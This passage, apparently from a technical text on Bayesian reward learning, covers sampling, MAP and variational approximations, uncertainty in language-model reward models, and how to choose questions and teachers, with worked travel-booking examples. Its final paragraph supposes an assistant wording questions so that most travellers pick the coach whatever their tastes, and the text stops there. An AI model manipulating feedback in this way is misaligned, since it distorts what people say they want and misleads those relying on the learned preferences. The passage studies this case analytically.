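Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose boarding an express has a Q of 6 and leads to a city where the best onward step has a Q of 5. With γ = 0.9, the reward for boarding the express is 6 − 0.9 × 5 = 1.5. The sampler computes the likelihood from the Q-values and the prior from the rewards, and corrects for the change of variables from rewards to Q-values, much as one must when converting a density over w into a density over r.

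This calculation is also smooth enough for the sampler to use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the log posterior to propose distant candidates that are still plausible. PolicyWalk's small random steps produce long runs of nearly identical samples. The paper therefore measures the time per effective sample, meaning the time needed to gain as much information as one independent draw would give. On grid worlds of three sizes, the times in seconds were:

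| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian steps | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, the better proposals made PolicyWalk 13 times as fast, and starting from Q-values sped it up by a further factor of 24. On the smallest grid, the two methods' samples did not differ significantly for any of the nine rewards.

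That grid has a goal worth 10 and a hazard worth −30. In the samples, the goal's reward was either positive or slightly negative. A negative reward is possible because reaching the goal ends the task, so an expert might go there just to escape worse squares. The goal's reward was negative only in samples where other squares' rewards were negative too, a connection that separate error bars for each square would not have shown.

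For continuous tasks, ValueWalk samples the weights of a neural network that outputs Q-values. It took 2 to 19 hours on three standard control problems, so it is still too slow for many uses.

### Keeping only the best candidate

It takes less computation to search only for the single candidate with the highest posterior probability, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this by repeatedly moving the rewards in the direction that raises the posterior fastest. Each policy is optimal for a region of reward functions, so their program stores the regions it has visited and plans again only when it enters a new one. They also show that several non-Bayesian methods amount to MAP estimation with particular priors and likelihoods.

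Choi and Kim argue that the MAP estimate is better than the posterior mean, because the mean averages in many reward functions that conflict with the expert's behaviour. In their example, an expert moves along a chain of five states whose true rewards are 0.1 at one end and 1 at the other, and the best policy for the posterior mean differs from the expert's. They say they centred the prior on the true rewards, but they also restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, which moves the prior means to about 0.47 and 0.54 and leaves only the prior's peak at the truth. This favours the MAP estimate, because it is the peak of the posterior. Their second version is fairer because it uses a uniform prior, and the posterior mean still gives the wrong policy.

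In their larger tests, on grids of 576 and 1,024 squares, the MAP estimate led to slightly better policies than the sampled mean when both used the correct Gaussian prior. With a uniform prior, the sampled mean was closer to the true weights in all four cases where they could compare the two. They list no sampling results for the largest problems, which had 576 and 1,024 weights.

The location of the peak also depends on how the designer describes the candidates. After the traveller's two answers, the density over w is highest at 0.58, so an assistant that keeps only the peak books the train. If the designer expresses the same beliefs in terms of the ratio r = w/(1 − w), the density over r is highest at about 0.6, which corresponds to w = 0.37, and the assistant books the coach. Under either description, the full posterior gives a 61% chance that the train is better.

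### Fitting a simpler distribution

Variational inference turns the update into an optimisation problem. The designer chooses a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, and a program looks for the member q closest to the posterior p. The program measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which is the average under q of log(q/p). The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

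The program cannot calculate the divergence from the posterior directly, because that requires the evidence. It uses this identity instead:

log evidence = lower bound + KL(q ‖ posterior)
lower bound = average under q of log P(D | R) − KL(q ‖ prior)

The log evidence is fixed for the given feedback D, so raising the lower bound must reduce the divergence from the posterior. The lower bound involves only the likelihood and the prior, so the program can calculate or estimate it.

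With the three candidates from the travel example, the log evidence for the two answers is −1.366, and the lower bound equals it only when q is the exact posterior. If q is the prior, with a third on each candidate, the bound is −1.447. If q puts everything on the middle candidate, which explains the answers best, the bound drops to −2.105 because this q is far from the prior.

This method tends to produce overconfident answers. The divergence is an average under q, so it penalises q heavily for covering places where the posterior is low, but much less for missing places where the posterior is high. If the posterior has two equal, well-separated peaks, the best single Gaussian often covers only one.

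Ignoring correlations has a similar effect. In the earlier example with numeric ratings, the weights on speed and cheapness each ended with a variance of 0.30, and their covariance was −0.20. The closest Gaussian that treats the two weights as independent gives each a variance of only 0.17. Its 90% intervals would contain the true weight 78% of the time.

### AVRIL

Chan and van der Schaar applied variational inference to demonstrations in a method called AVRIL. One neural network takes a state and outputs the mean and variance of its reward, which together make up q. A second network outputs Q-values. The program trains both at once, without planning, by maximising

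sum over demonstrated steps of [ log P(a | s, Q) − KL(q ‖ prior) + λ × log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)) ]

The first term favors Q-values that make the expert's actions likely, and the second keeps the rewards close to the prior. The third keeps the networks consistent with each other. Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) is the reward that the Q-values imply for a step, and the term is high when that reward is likely under q. The constant λ sets how strictly the objective enforces this consistency.

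AVRIL needs only recorded behaviour, so Chan and van der Schaar could use it on real medical data without letting a program experiment on patients. AVRIL took one to five minutes on the control problems that took ValueWalk hours.

Each reward function has its own Q-values, so one set of Q-values cannot represent a distribution of reward functions. Chan and van der Schaar call joint training "theoretically suspect" for this reason. Tying the rewards to a single set removes much of the uncertainty that q should express. On ValueWalk's smallest grid, the true rewards of both the goal and the hazard were extremely unlikely under AVRIL's posterior.

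*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures the damage on 100 random grid worlds and proposes a remedy, QVIRL. This method puts the variational distribution on the Q-values, including the correlations between them, and derives the rewards from it. Policy scores in the table run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for the best possible:

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
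| True reward inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Expert's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Score of the policy learned from the mean reward | 75 | 71 | −22 |

AVRIL was also very sensitive to λ. If λ was too low, the posterior went back to the prior, and if it was too high, the posterior shrank towards a single point. The table shows AVRIL at the value of λ that best matched the sampler on separate grids, so a user with no sampler for comparison would probably get worse results. QVIRL's good calibration is harder to confirm on larger tasks, where no sampler can provide a reference.

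### Learning from four kinds of feedback at once

Baur and colleagues extend AVRIL to comparisons, ratings and stops in their method, MAVRL. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of each kind of feedback.
2. Use the reward network to get a mean and variance for every step in the batch, and draw a random reward from each of those Gaussians.
3. Use the second network to get Q-values.
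4. Calculate the log-likelihood of each signal. Comparisons and ratings need only the rewards, while demonstrations and stops need the Q-values.
5. Add the log-likelihoods to AVRIL's other two terms, and adjust both networks to raise the total.

They tested it on three grid worlds and three control problems with simulated feedback. In the grid worlds, the learner received 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, one demonstration and 256 stops. In Lunar Lander, where the task is to land a spacecraft, it received 32 demonstrations and 256 signals of each other kind. The scores use the same scale as before, except that a learned policy can exceed 100 by beating the reference policy:

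| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 80 | 41 | 84 | 100 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80 | 95 | 59 | 90 | 100 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 | 47 | 60 | 46 | 95 |
| Acrobot | 74 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| CartPole | 92 | 97 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Lunar Lander | 48 | 116 | 57 | 69 | 94 |

The learned rewards show why combining signals can help. Demonstrations left little uncertainty along the expert's path but a great deal elsewhere. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes gave high rewards to squares that the agent merely passed through often. Ratings identified the goal, and stops identified the places to avoid.

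Part of the advantage came from having more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues allowed a total of 64 signals on each grid, all four kinds together scored 62, 53 and 46, while the best single kind scored 62, 70 and 75. Demonstrations combined with ratings did best on two of the grids, with 99 and 88. A designer who can collect only a few signals would therefore probably do better to collect one or two informative kinds of feedback than some of every kind.

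On the grids, MAVRL took about 5 seconds to train, compared with 155 for Markov chain sampling, and led to policies that were as good or better. MAVRL took 47 seconds on Lunar Lander, where sampling was impractical. Averaging separately learned reward functions did substantially worse than MAVRL.

MAVRL's variances may be wrong even if it runs fast and its policies are good. One reason is that it keeps AVRIL's single set of Q-values. Another is that Bayes' rule adds up the log-likelihoods of all the signals and gives the divergence from the prior a weight of 1, whereas Baur and colleagues tune that weight between 0.001 and 2, and their formula averages the log-likelihoods within each kind of feedback. Unless the program corrects for this, 256 comparisons count no more than 32 would, and the variances reflect the tuning as well as the feedback.

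### Reward models for language models

A reward model for a language model can have billions of weights, so its developers approximate much more roughly. Their methods replace the prior and the posterior with the following:

| Method | In place of the prior | In place of the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Random starting weights | Several trained models, usually counted equally |
| Laplace approximation on adapters | A Gaussian over the adapter weights | A Gaussian centred on the trained adapter weights |
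| AVRIL for text | A fixed distribution over rewards | A mean and variance for the reward at each point in the text |
| Bayesian process reward model | Equal weights on the members of an ensemble | Unequal weights, predicted separately for each partial solution |

*RewardUQ* (2026) sets out a common framework for such models, in which each model gives upper and lower bounds on each reward, and hence on the probability that a person would prefer one response to another. The bounds should be calibrated against the true probabilities, but this is hard to check with ordinary preference data, which often contains one judgement per pair of responses. If a model gives many pairs a probability of 70%, with bounds of 60% and 80%, one judgement per pair can show whether the 70% is right on average. Checking the bounds for a particular pair would take repeated judgements of that pair.

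**Ensembles.** Developers train several reward models from different random starting points and use the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. The compute required grows with the number of models, unless they share most of their weights. Because comparisons depend only on differences in reward, the relevant spread is in the predicted difference in reward between two responses, not in the predicted reward of one.

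**Laplace approximations.** *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) trains a reward model in the usual way and then fits a Gaussian around its adapter weights, a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the language model's own weights fixed. The paper treats the reward as a linear function of small changes in those weights, so the reward of each response also has a Gaussian distribution, centred on the reward the ordinary model gives.

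Even for adapters, calculating the exact curvature for the Laplace approximation requires too much computation. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the usual shortcuts. One is to replace the curvature with the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions respond to its weights. The others are to treat each layer separately and to store each layer's result as a product of two smaller matrices. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that these matrices still take a lot of memory, and that the method needs extra gradient calculations each time someone uses the model.

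*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* credits this approach with improving calibration in fine-tuned language models. That supports the method in general, but it is weaker evidence that the method estimates the variance of a reward accurately. The approximation also describes only one peak of the posterior and ignores uncertainty about the weights that were held fixed.

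**Variational methods.** *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adapts AVRIL to text. It treats each token (a word or part of a word) as an action. A language model outputs a mean and variance for the reward after each token, and Q-values for the possible next tokens.

With two small models, their method gave the preferred response the higher reward in 62% to 75% of pairs, depending on the data, compared with 59% to 70% for the standard method. The benefit mostly disappeared after they trained a larger model on the learned rewards. On helpfulness, for instance, 97% of comparisons with the standard method were ties.

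These tests do not measure the variances, and the training objective does not reliably show whether they are accurate. In the derivation, the term to maximise is log(1 − p), where p is the probability of a rejected response. The implemented formula uses −log p instead, which can grow without limit, so the objective is no longer a lower bound on the evidence.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) fits a variational distribution to the weights of a reward function, using comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model. It treats a wide posterior as a sign that many reward functions explain the behaviour equally well. A narrow posterior is harder to interpret because it can also result from the approximation, so the framework tests the posterior's reliability before anyone uses the reward.

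Process reward models score each step of a solution by the probability that continuing from there will lead to a correct answer. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the members of an ensemble as the candidates. To get data, they let a language model continue each partial solution several times and count the successes.

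Suppose one member predicts a success rate of 0.9 and another 0.5, and 10 of 16 continuations succeed. The likelihood is about 44 times as high under the second prediction, so with equal priors the second member gets 98% of the weight. New problems come without such counts, so the researchers train another network to predict the weights from the partial solution. A member can therefore have a high weight on one problem and a low weight on the next, whereas in ordinary Bayesian updating a candidate has one posterior probability after all the data.

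To correct a known bias, they then shift weight towards the members that predict lower rewards. Strong models often produce the training data, so the predicted success rates are too high for the weaker models that later use them. The shift is not based on evidence about which member is right.

On four sets of problems, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 0.26 for a standard model and 0.19 for the ensemble. Another method, which represents each reward by a Beta distribution, had a gap of 0.29, so adding a distribution does not by itself improve calibration. The ensemble's gap was calculated from the weighted average of its members' predictions, so it does not measure whether the members disagree by the right amount.

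### Signs that an approximation has failed

**Chains that disagree.** Someone using a sampler can run several chains from widely separated starting points and compare them. The usual measure is R-hat, which for long chains is approximately

R-hat = √(1 + variance of the chains' means / average variance within a chain)

An R-hat close to 1 suggests that the chains agree. If one chain settles around w = 0.3 and another around 0.7, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, R-hat is 3. ValueWalk's chains on the smallest grid had an R-hat of at most 1.01 for every reward. But R-hat can't detect a peak that every chain missed, or an error in the formula that all the chains use, such as a missing normaliser.

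The most direct test for overconfident variances, which revealed them in AVRIL, uses simulated teachers. A designer draws utility functions from the prior, simulates a teacher for each, runs the approximation, and counts how often the 90% intervals contain the true values. With an exact posterior, they would do so 90% of the time on average. The test needs no real feedback, but it can't show whether the prior and the model of the teacher fit real people.

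Another check is to draw candidates from q and calculate prior × likelihood / q for each one. If q is the exact posterior, this ratio always equals the evidence. In the travel example, using the prior as q gives ratios of 0.134, 0.366 and 0.266, while using the posterior gives 0.255 every time. Widely varying ratios mean q is a poor fit, but equal ratios don't rule out a poor fit, because q may never produce candidates from part of the posterior. With demonstrations, each ratio requires planning, so a designer may be able to calculate only a few hundred.

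Feedback the program did not use in training can also reveal overconfidence. With few demonstrations of Lunar Lander, AVRIL gave the expert's actions an average log-probability of about −10, equivalent to a probability of about 1 in 20,000. Random guessing among the four actions would have given 1 in 4. AVRIL's predictions also tended to become less certain as it saw more demonstrations. A correct posterior can also become less certain after surprising feedback, but a persistent trend suggests the method was too confident at the start.

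**Shared errors in ensembles.** Disagreement between the members of an ensemble reflects only the errors they do not share. If shared errors make up 80% of the variance of each member's error, the standard deviation between members is only about 45% of the true standard error. Members trained on the same feedback can easily share errors. If the people giving feedback tended to favour long answers, every member will learn to reward length, and the members will all overrate a bad long answer with little disagreement.

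Members can also become nearly identical during training. Qiao and colleagues try to prevent this by adding the output of a different fixed, random network to each member. Training can cancel the random part where there is plenty of data, but elsewhere the members continue to differ. They still share one language model, so none can use information that the model doesn't pass on. To detect shared errors, a designer has to collect new feedback on unfamiliar problems and check whether the members disagree more where their average is further from the truth.

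## Choosing actions and questions from the posterior

Suppose the assistant must now book one of two new trips, (5, 0) or (0, 6), and can't ask the traveller anything more. (The cheapness scale now runs to 6.) The first trip is worth 5w and the second 6(1 − w), so they tie at w = 6/11, or about 0.545. With the posterior from the traveller's two answers, the utilities are:

| | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | Average |
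|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.175 | 0.478 | 0.348 | |
| (5, 0) | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.76 |
| (0, 6) | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.69 |
| Better of the two | 4.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.66 |

The trip (0, 6) is better if w = 0.5, the most probable candidate, or if the user is a saver, so there is a 65% chance that it is the better trip. But an assistant that maximises average utility books (5, 0), whose average is higher by just 0.07. This is because taking (5, 0) loses only 0.5 if w = 0.5, while taking (0, 6) loses 2.8 if the user is a speed-lover.

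Both utilities are linear in w, so the mean of w is enough to find this answer. The mean is 0.552, which gives expected utilities of 5 × 0.552 = 2.76 and 6 × 0.448 = 2.69.

### The best policy for the mean reward

Ramachandran and Amir proved that the same shortcut works for policies with many steps. If the learner will get no more feedback, the policy with the highest expected value is the one that is optimal for the posterior mean of the reward function. The proof is short:

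1. Fix a policy and a starting state s. The policy's value is V(s) = n₁R(s₁) + … + n_N R(s_N), where nᵢ is the expected number of visits to state sᵢ, with later visits discounted.
2. The visit counts depend on the policy and the environment but not on the rewards. Averaging V(s) over the posterior therefore just replaces each reward with its mean.
3. The policy with the highest average value is then the one that is optimal for the mean rewards.
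4. The loss from a policy is the value of the best policy for the true rewards minus the value of this one. The first term doesn't depend on which policy the learner picks, so the same policy also has the lowest expected loss.

The learner therefore has to plan only once, for the mean reward function, instead of comparing every policy under every candidate. The theorem assumes that the learner knows how the environment works. It also doesn't apply if the learner may receive more feedback, because an action can then be worth taking for the information it reveals.

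Ramachandran and Amir state the result for several ways of combining the losses from different starting states. Their proof covers adding or averaging the losses, but the result can fail when only the largest loss counts. For example, suppose there are three candidate reward functions, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and two separate starting states with two actions each. In the first state, one action loses 1 under candidate 1 and the other loses 1 under candidate 3. In the second, one action loses 1 under candidate 2 and the other loses 1 under candidate 3. Maximising the mean reward selects the action with a 0.3 chance of loss in each state, so the largest loss is 1 with probability 0.6. Choosing the other action in both states reduces that probability to 0.4, because both of those actions lose only under candidate 3.

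### The mean or the most probable candidate

The posterior mean is also the best single estimate of the rewards for minimising squared error, while the posterior median is best for minimising absolute error.

The theorem seems to conflict with the five-state chain that Choi and Kim use to argue against the posterior mean. In the chain, one action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the first state. The expert always takes the first action, to reach the large reward at the far end. The best policy for the posterior mean takes the second action in the first state, so an agent following it never leaves that state.

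That is a serious error, but it depends on how reliable the learner thinks the expert is. Choi and Kim show that the reward functions that make a given policy optimal are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so any average of these functions also makes the policy optimal. The mean can therefore conflict with a fully observed expert only if the posterior gives some probability to reward functions under which the expert made mistakes. A learner that is sure the expert makes no mistakes should raise beta, which removes the conflict. If the learner expects mistakes at the assumed rate, it does better on average by departing from the expert's policy here.

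In Choi and Kim's grid tests, the most probable candidate also led to better policies than the sampled mean, even with the correct Gaussian prior. But the theorem guarantees that the exact mean does at least as well on average when the prior and likelihood are correct. The advantage under the correct prior must therefore have another cause, such as sampling error, experts who don't follow the assumed likelihood, or chance, since each figure averages only ten sets of demonstrations.

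### A common scale

As the first section showed, an average over candidates depends on how each one's utilities are scaled. The weights have summed to one so far, but a designer could just as reasonably set the larger weight to one. The saver's weights would then be 0.25 and 1, the middle candidate's 1 and 1, and the speed-lover's 1 and 0.25. Each candidate still ranks the trips the same way, and the posterior is also unchanged if the designer adjusts each candidate's beta to match. But (5, 0) now averages 4.34 and (0, 6) averages 4.44, so the assistant books (0, 6) instead of (5, 0).

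Under the new convention, the middle candidate's preferences count twice as much as before, and the other two candidates' preferences count only 1.25 times as much. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, acknowledges the difficulty and suggests that readers concerned about it treat utility as an amount of money. That would give the assistant a usable unit if it can learn how much each traveller would pay for a better trip, but a pound may matter more to one traveller than to another.

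### What a question is worth

Suppose the assistant can ask a question before it books. If it could learn w exactly, it would always pick the better trip and average 3.66 (last row of the first table). Booking without asking averages 2.76, so perfect knowledge of w is worth 0.90, which is the most any question can be worth for this booking.

A real question gives less. The value of information of a question q is the expected improvement in the decision:

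value(q) = sum over answers r of P(r) × [best average utility after r] − [best average utility now]

Suppose the assistant asks which of the two trips the traveller prefers, and beta is still 1. The three candidates pick (5, 0) with probabilities 0.022, 0.378 and 0.943. Bayes' rule gives:

| | Traveller picks (5, 0) | Traveller picks (0, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this answer | 0.512 | 0.488 |
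| Posterior for w = 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.007, 0.352, 0.640 | 0.350, 0.609, 0.041 |
| Mean of w | 0.690 | 0.407 |
| Average utility of (5, 0) | 3.45 | 2.04 |
| Average utility of (0, 6) | 1.86 | 3.56 |

The assistant would book whichever trip the traveller picks, so its expected utility from asking is 0.512 × 3.45 + 0.488 × 3.56 = 3.50. The question therefore raises expected utility by 3.50 − 2.76 = 0.74.

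If answering a question lowers the traveller's utility by 0.2 units, the assistant should ask once and then book, because all further questions together can add at most 0.90 − 0.74 = 0.16. Before subtracting this loss, a question's value is zero if no answer would change the booking, and it is never negative because the assistant could ignore the answer. This assumes that asking doesn't itself change the answers, an assumption discussed in the next section.

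### Questions about prenatal tests

Chajewska and colleagues used this rule to advise women on prenatal diagnosis. Each woman had to decide whether to have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, and whether to end the pregnancy after seeing the result. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage, but the riskier one is more accurate and doctors can perform it earlier. The model had 108 outcomes, too many to ask each woman about.

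Their program repeats four steps:

1. Find the best strategy under the current distribution over utility functions.
2. Estimate the expected loss from recommending it. If the loss is below a threshold, stop.
3. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information.
4. Update the distribution on the answer.

The expected loss in step 2 is how much better the woman's own best strategy would be than the recommended one, averaged over the posterior. It equals the value of perfect knowledge, which is 0.90 in the travel example. The program estimates it by drawing utility functions at random and finding the best strategy for each.

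Each question is a standard gamble, so the program has to choose both an outcome and the lottery's probability p. Although p can take infinitely many values, Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable one is always a point where two strategies have equal expected utility. Each strategy's expected utility is a linear function of the utility being asked about, so the best strategy changes only where two lines cross. In the travel example, the lines cross at w = 6/11. An error-free answer to "Is w above 6/11?" would be worth the full 0.90, as much as knowing w exactly.

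They tested the program on utility functions that an earlier study had elicited from 51 pregnant women. They divided the women into five groups, fitted the prior to four groups and tested on the fifth, for every possible age of the mother. Utilities ran from 0 to 1:

| | Looser threshold | Tighter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions, depending on age | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.9 to 9.0 |
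| Fewest and most questions | 2 and 16 | 3 and 16 |
| Average loss, depending on age | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.015 |
| Largest loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

These are few questions for 108 outcomes. The expected loss was usually higher than the actual loss, so the program tended to ask more questions than necessary. But one person can still get a bad recommendation when the average loss is low, as the loss of 0.28 shows. The test also used recorded utilities, whereas real patients can get tired or misunderstand a gamble, so it gives little evidence about how many questions they would need.

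Chajewska and colleagues compared their results with those of an earlier method from *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 1998). That method groups the utility functions in a database into clusters, then uses a decision tree of simple questions to assign each new person to a cluster. The newer program asked far fewer questions. Its losses were similar at the looser threshold and much lower at the tighter one.

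### Planning several questions ahead

Choosing the single most valuable question ignores what later questions could add. Boutilier gives an example with seven outcomes, the first six of which are arranged in a ring. The user values two neighbouring outcomes in the ring at between 0.9 and 1 each, and the other four at no more than 0.1. Each of the six possible pairs is equally likely. For each pair, the program can choose a decision that gives either outcome with equal probability. It can also choose a safe decision that always gives the seventh outcome, worth about 0.75.

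If the program knew the pair, it could get about 0.95. Suppose it asks whether the user loves the first outcome. If the user says yes, two pairs remain, and the best gamble between them averages 0.725, slightly worse than the safe decision. If the user says no, four pairs remain, and the safe decision beats the best gamble by more. This question therefore has a value of zero, and so does every other single question. A program that looks only one step ahead asks nothing and takes the safe decision.

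Two or three questions answered without error would identify the pair. With Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, they would incur a total penalty of about 0.05 on average and raise the expected utility by 0.20.

Boutilier's solution is to treat the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which the learner cannot see the true state directly. The parts are:

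- **State:** the user's utility function, which never changes.
- **Actions:** every question, plus every final decision. A final decision ends the process.
- **Observations:** the answers, which can be wrong with a known probability.
- **Rewards:** minus the cost of each question, and the expected utility of the final decision.

The value of having the distribution P over utility functions is then

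V(P) = the larger of
 best expected utility of deciding now
 best over questions q of [ −cost(q) + γ × sum over answers r of P(r) × V(P after r) ]

The second line contains V again, so it includes the value of all later questions. The one-step rule replaces that V with the value of deciding immediately.

V is difficult to compute because it is a function of a whole probability distribution. Boutilier approximated it with quadratic functions, which he fitted before the conversation began. The fitting took more than three hours for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, but choosing each question then took only hundredths of a second. The results were preliminary, and the approximation was so rough that the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. As Boutilier notes, looking two or three questions ahead with the original method would also solve the example with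 seven outcomes, but the program would have to do this while the user waits.

### Other rules for choosing questions

Many learners don't know which decisions their posterior will have to support. They can choose questions by how much they expect to learn instead. The information gain of a question is

gain(q) = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if u were known

Uncertainty here is the entropy, the sum of −P(r) log₂ P(r) over the possible answers r, in bits. The information gain is high when the learner can't predict the answer but could if it knew which candidate utility function was correct. Bıyık uses questions with high information gain to make up for how little a robot learns from each comparison.

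Under another rule, volume removal, the learner asks the question whose answer will, on average, remove the most probability from the posterior before the learner divides by the evidence. An answer with probability P(r) leaves a total probability of P(r), so it removes 1 − P(r).

The rules can disagree sharply. Suppose the assistant also gives even odds to whether the traveller cares about legroom, which is the same on both trips. Four possible questions then compare as follows:

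| Question | Value of information | Information gain (bits) | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) or (0, 6)? | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| (3, 0) or (0, 3), again? | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Do you care about legroom? (answered without error) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Which of two identical trips? | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Information gain ranks the legroom question first, although the answer can't affect this booking. That ranking makes sense if the assistant expects to book many other trips, but not if it expects to book only this one. Information gain depends only on probabilities, so the designer doesn't need to put the candidates' utilities on a common scale.

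Volume removal has a worse problem, which is that it can favor useless questions. If the learner gives each answer a 50% chance, either answer removes half the volume, even when the two trips are identical and the teacher picks at random. Before rounding, this useless question scores slightly higher than the useful comparison in the first row. A designer who uses this rule has to exclude such questions in some other way.

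### Choosing whom to ask

When several people can answer, the learner can also choose which one to ask. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that the most reliable teacher is not always the most informative. Suppose the learner knows that A is better than B, but not whether the gap in utility is 0.2 or 2. A teacher with a beta of 20 picks A at least 98% of the time in both cases, so the answer reveals almost nothing about the size of the gap. A teacher with a beta of 1 picks A 55% of the time if the gap is small and 88% if it is large, so this teacher's mistakes help the learner estimate the gap.

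Their learner knows each teacher's beta. Before each question, it calculates the expected error of its posterior after an answer from each teacher, and asks the teacher for whom this error is lowest. They measured error both by the average squared distance from the true weights and by how little probability density the posterior gives those weights.

They tested this on simulated restaurant recommendations with three features: cleanliness, spiciness and whether the restaurant suits vegans. The learner could choose among 21 teachers with betas from 0 to 4, and asked 100 questions about random pairs of restaurants. Over 100 repetitions, it learned the weights more accurately than learners that always asked the most reliable teacher, a random teacher or one with a beta of 1. It tended to ask reliable teachers first to find out which restaurants were better, then less reliable ones to find out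 by how much.

This result applies to learning the utility function, but not to every decision. If the assistant only has to choose between (5, 0) and (0, 6), the size of the gap between them doesn't matter once it knows which is better. Asking the teacher to compare them directly is worth 0.90 if the teacher never errs and 0.74 if the teacher has a beta of 1. The less reliable teacher is useful when knowing the size of the gap will help with other choices. The experiment also assumes that all 21 teachers have the same tastes, which is unlikely for restaurant customers.

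Barnett and colleagues reject volume removal for choosing teachers because they think it favours teachers with a high beta whether or not the posterior becomes more accurate. With the Bradley–Terry likelihood they use, it tends to favour teachers with a low beta. For the direct comparison, a teacher who never errs removes 45% of the volume on average, and one who answers at random removes 50%. Their conclusion still holds, because a rule that ranks random answers highest is useless for choosing teachers.

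### Guarding against bad cases

Maximising average utility can leave a substantial chance of a bad outcome. If the assistant books (5, 0), there is a 17.5% chance that the traveller is a saver and loses 3.8 compared with the other trip. With (0, 6), the largest possible loss is 2.8.

The most cautious rule, minimax regret, picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest, which here is (0, 6). It uses only the set of utility functions that are still possible, not their probabilities. Wang and Boutilier also use it to choose questions, aiming to reduce the largest possible loss with as few questions as possible.

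In this example, using minimax regret lowers average utility by only 0.07, but the loss can be much larger. If the assistant assigned 95% probability to the speed-lover and 5% to the saver, it would still choose (0, 6) under minimax regret, and the average utility would be 1.38 instead of 3.85.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a rule that accounts for how probable each reward function is. Their example is a hospital robot that learns to lift patients by watching people do it. Before using the robot, a hospital would want a limit on how much worse its policy could be than the best one. A limit based on the worst imaginable reward function is often too pessimistic, because that function puts all its weight on whichever feature makes the robot look worst, even if the demonstrations make such a function very unlikely.

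Brown and Niekum instead use the value at risk, which is the limit that the policy's loss stays within with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They draw reward functions from the posterior, calculate the policy's loss under each, and sort the losses. With 1,000 samples, the 950th smallest loss estimates the value at risk. To allow for sampling error, they use the 961st, which gives 95% confidence that the true value at risk is no higher. The weights must have a fixed scale here too, because doubling them all would double every loss, so Brown and Niekum make the weights' absolute values sum to one.

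The confidence level covers only sampling error. It assumes that the prior and the model of the teacher are correct. The formula also treats the samples as independent, although neighbouring samples in a Markov chain usually resemble each other.

The choice of action can also depend on the chosen probability. At 90%, the value at risk is 3.8 for (5, 0) and 2.8 for (0, 6), so the cautious choice is (0, 6). At 80%, it is 0.5 for (5, 0) and still 2.8 for (0, 6), so the cautious choice is (5, 0). Value at risk doesn't measure how bad the excluded cases are, so the 80% figure doesn't reflect the 17.5% chance of losing 3.8.

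A learner can use the same calculation to decide where it needs help. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a robot sees someone put a vase in the centre of a table. The person may want it in the centre, anywhere on the table, or near a cup. The robot calculates the value at risk of its current policy from each starting state and asks for a demonstration from the state where that value is highest. It stops asking when the value at risk is below a safety limit for every starting state. The robot can also carry out its policy from the riskiest state and ask the person to mark the good and bad parts.

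In simulated grids with 48 features, asking for actions this way reduced the loss faster than asking for them in the states where the robot was least certain what to do. Uncertainty about an action matters little if every available route has the same drawback. In one example, the robot could not avoid a blue square from some states, so more demonstrations there would not have improved its policy.

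When the person marked parts of a path instead, a method based on information gain learned more from each question, but it took 866 seconds to choose one, compared with 0.01 seconds for the risk-aware method. The risk-aware method is fast partly because it doesn't work out how each possible answer would change the posterior, so it can ask about a large risk that the answer will do little to reduce. That trade-off is reasonable if the person is waiting beside the robot, but less so if answers are hard to get and the robot has hours to choose each question.

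## When the learner can influence the feedback

The way a learner asks a question can change the answer. Suppose the travel assistant can word a question so that 90% of travellers pick the coach, whatever their tastes. The assistant starts with even odds on the traveller being the speed-lover or the saver. Under its usual likelihood, travellers pick the trip that suits them better 80% of the time.

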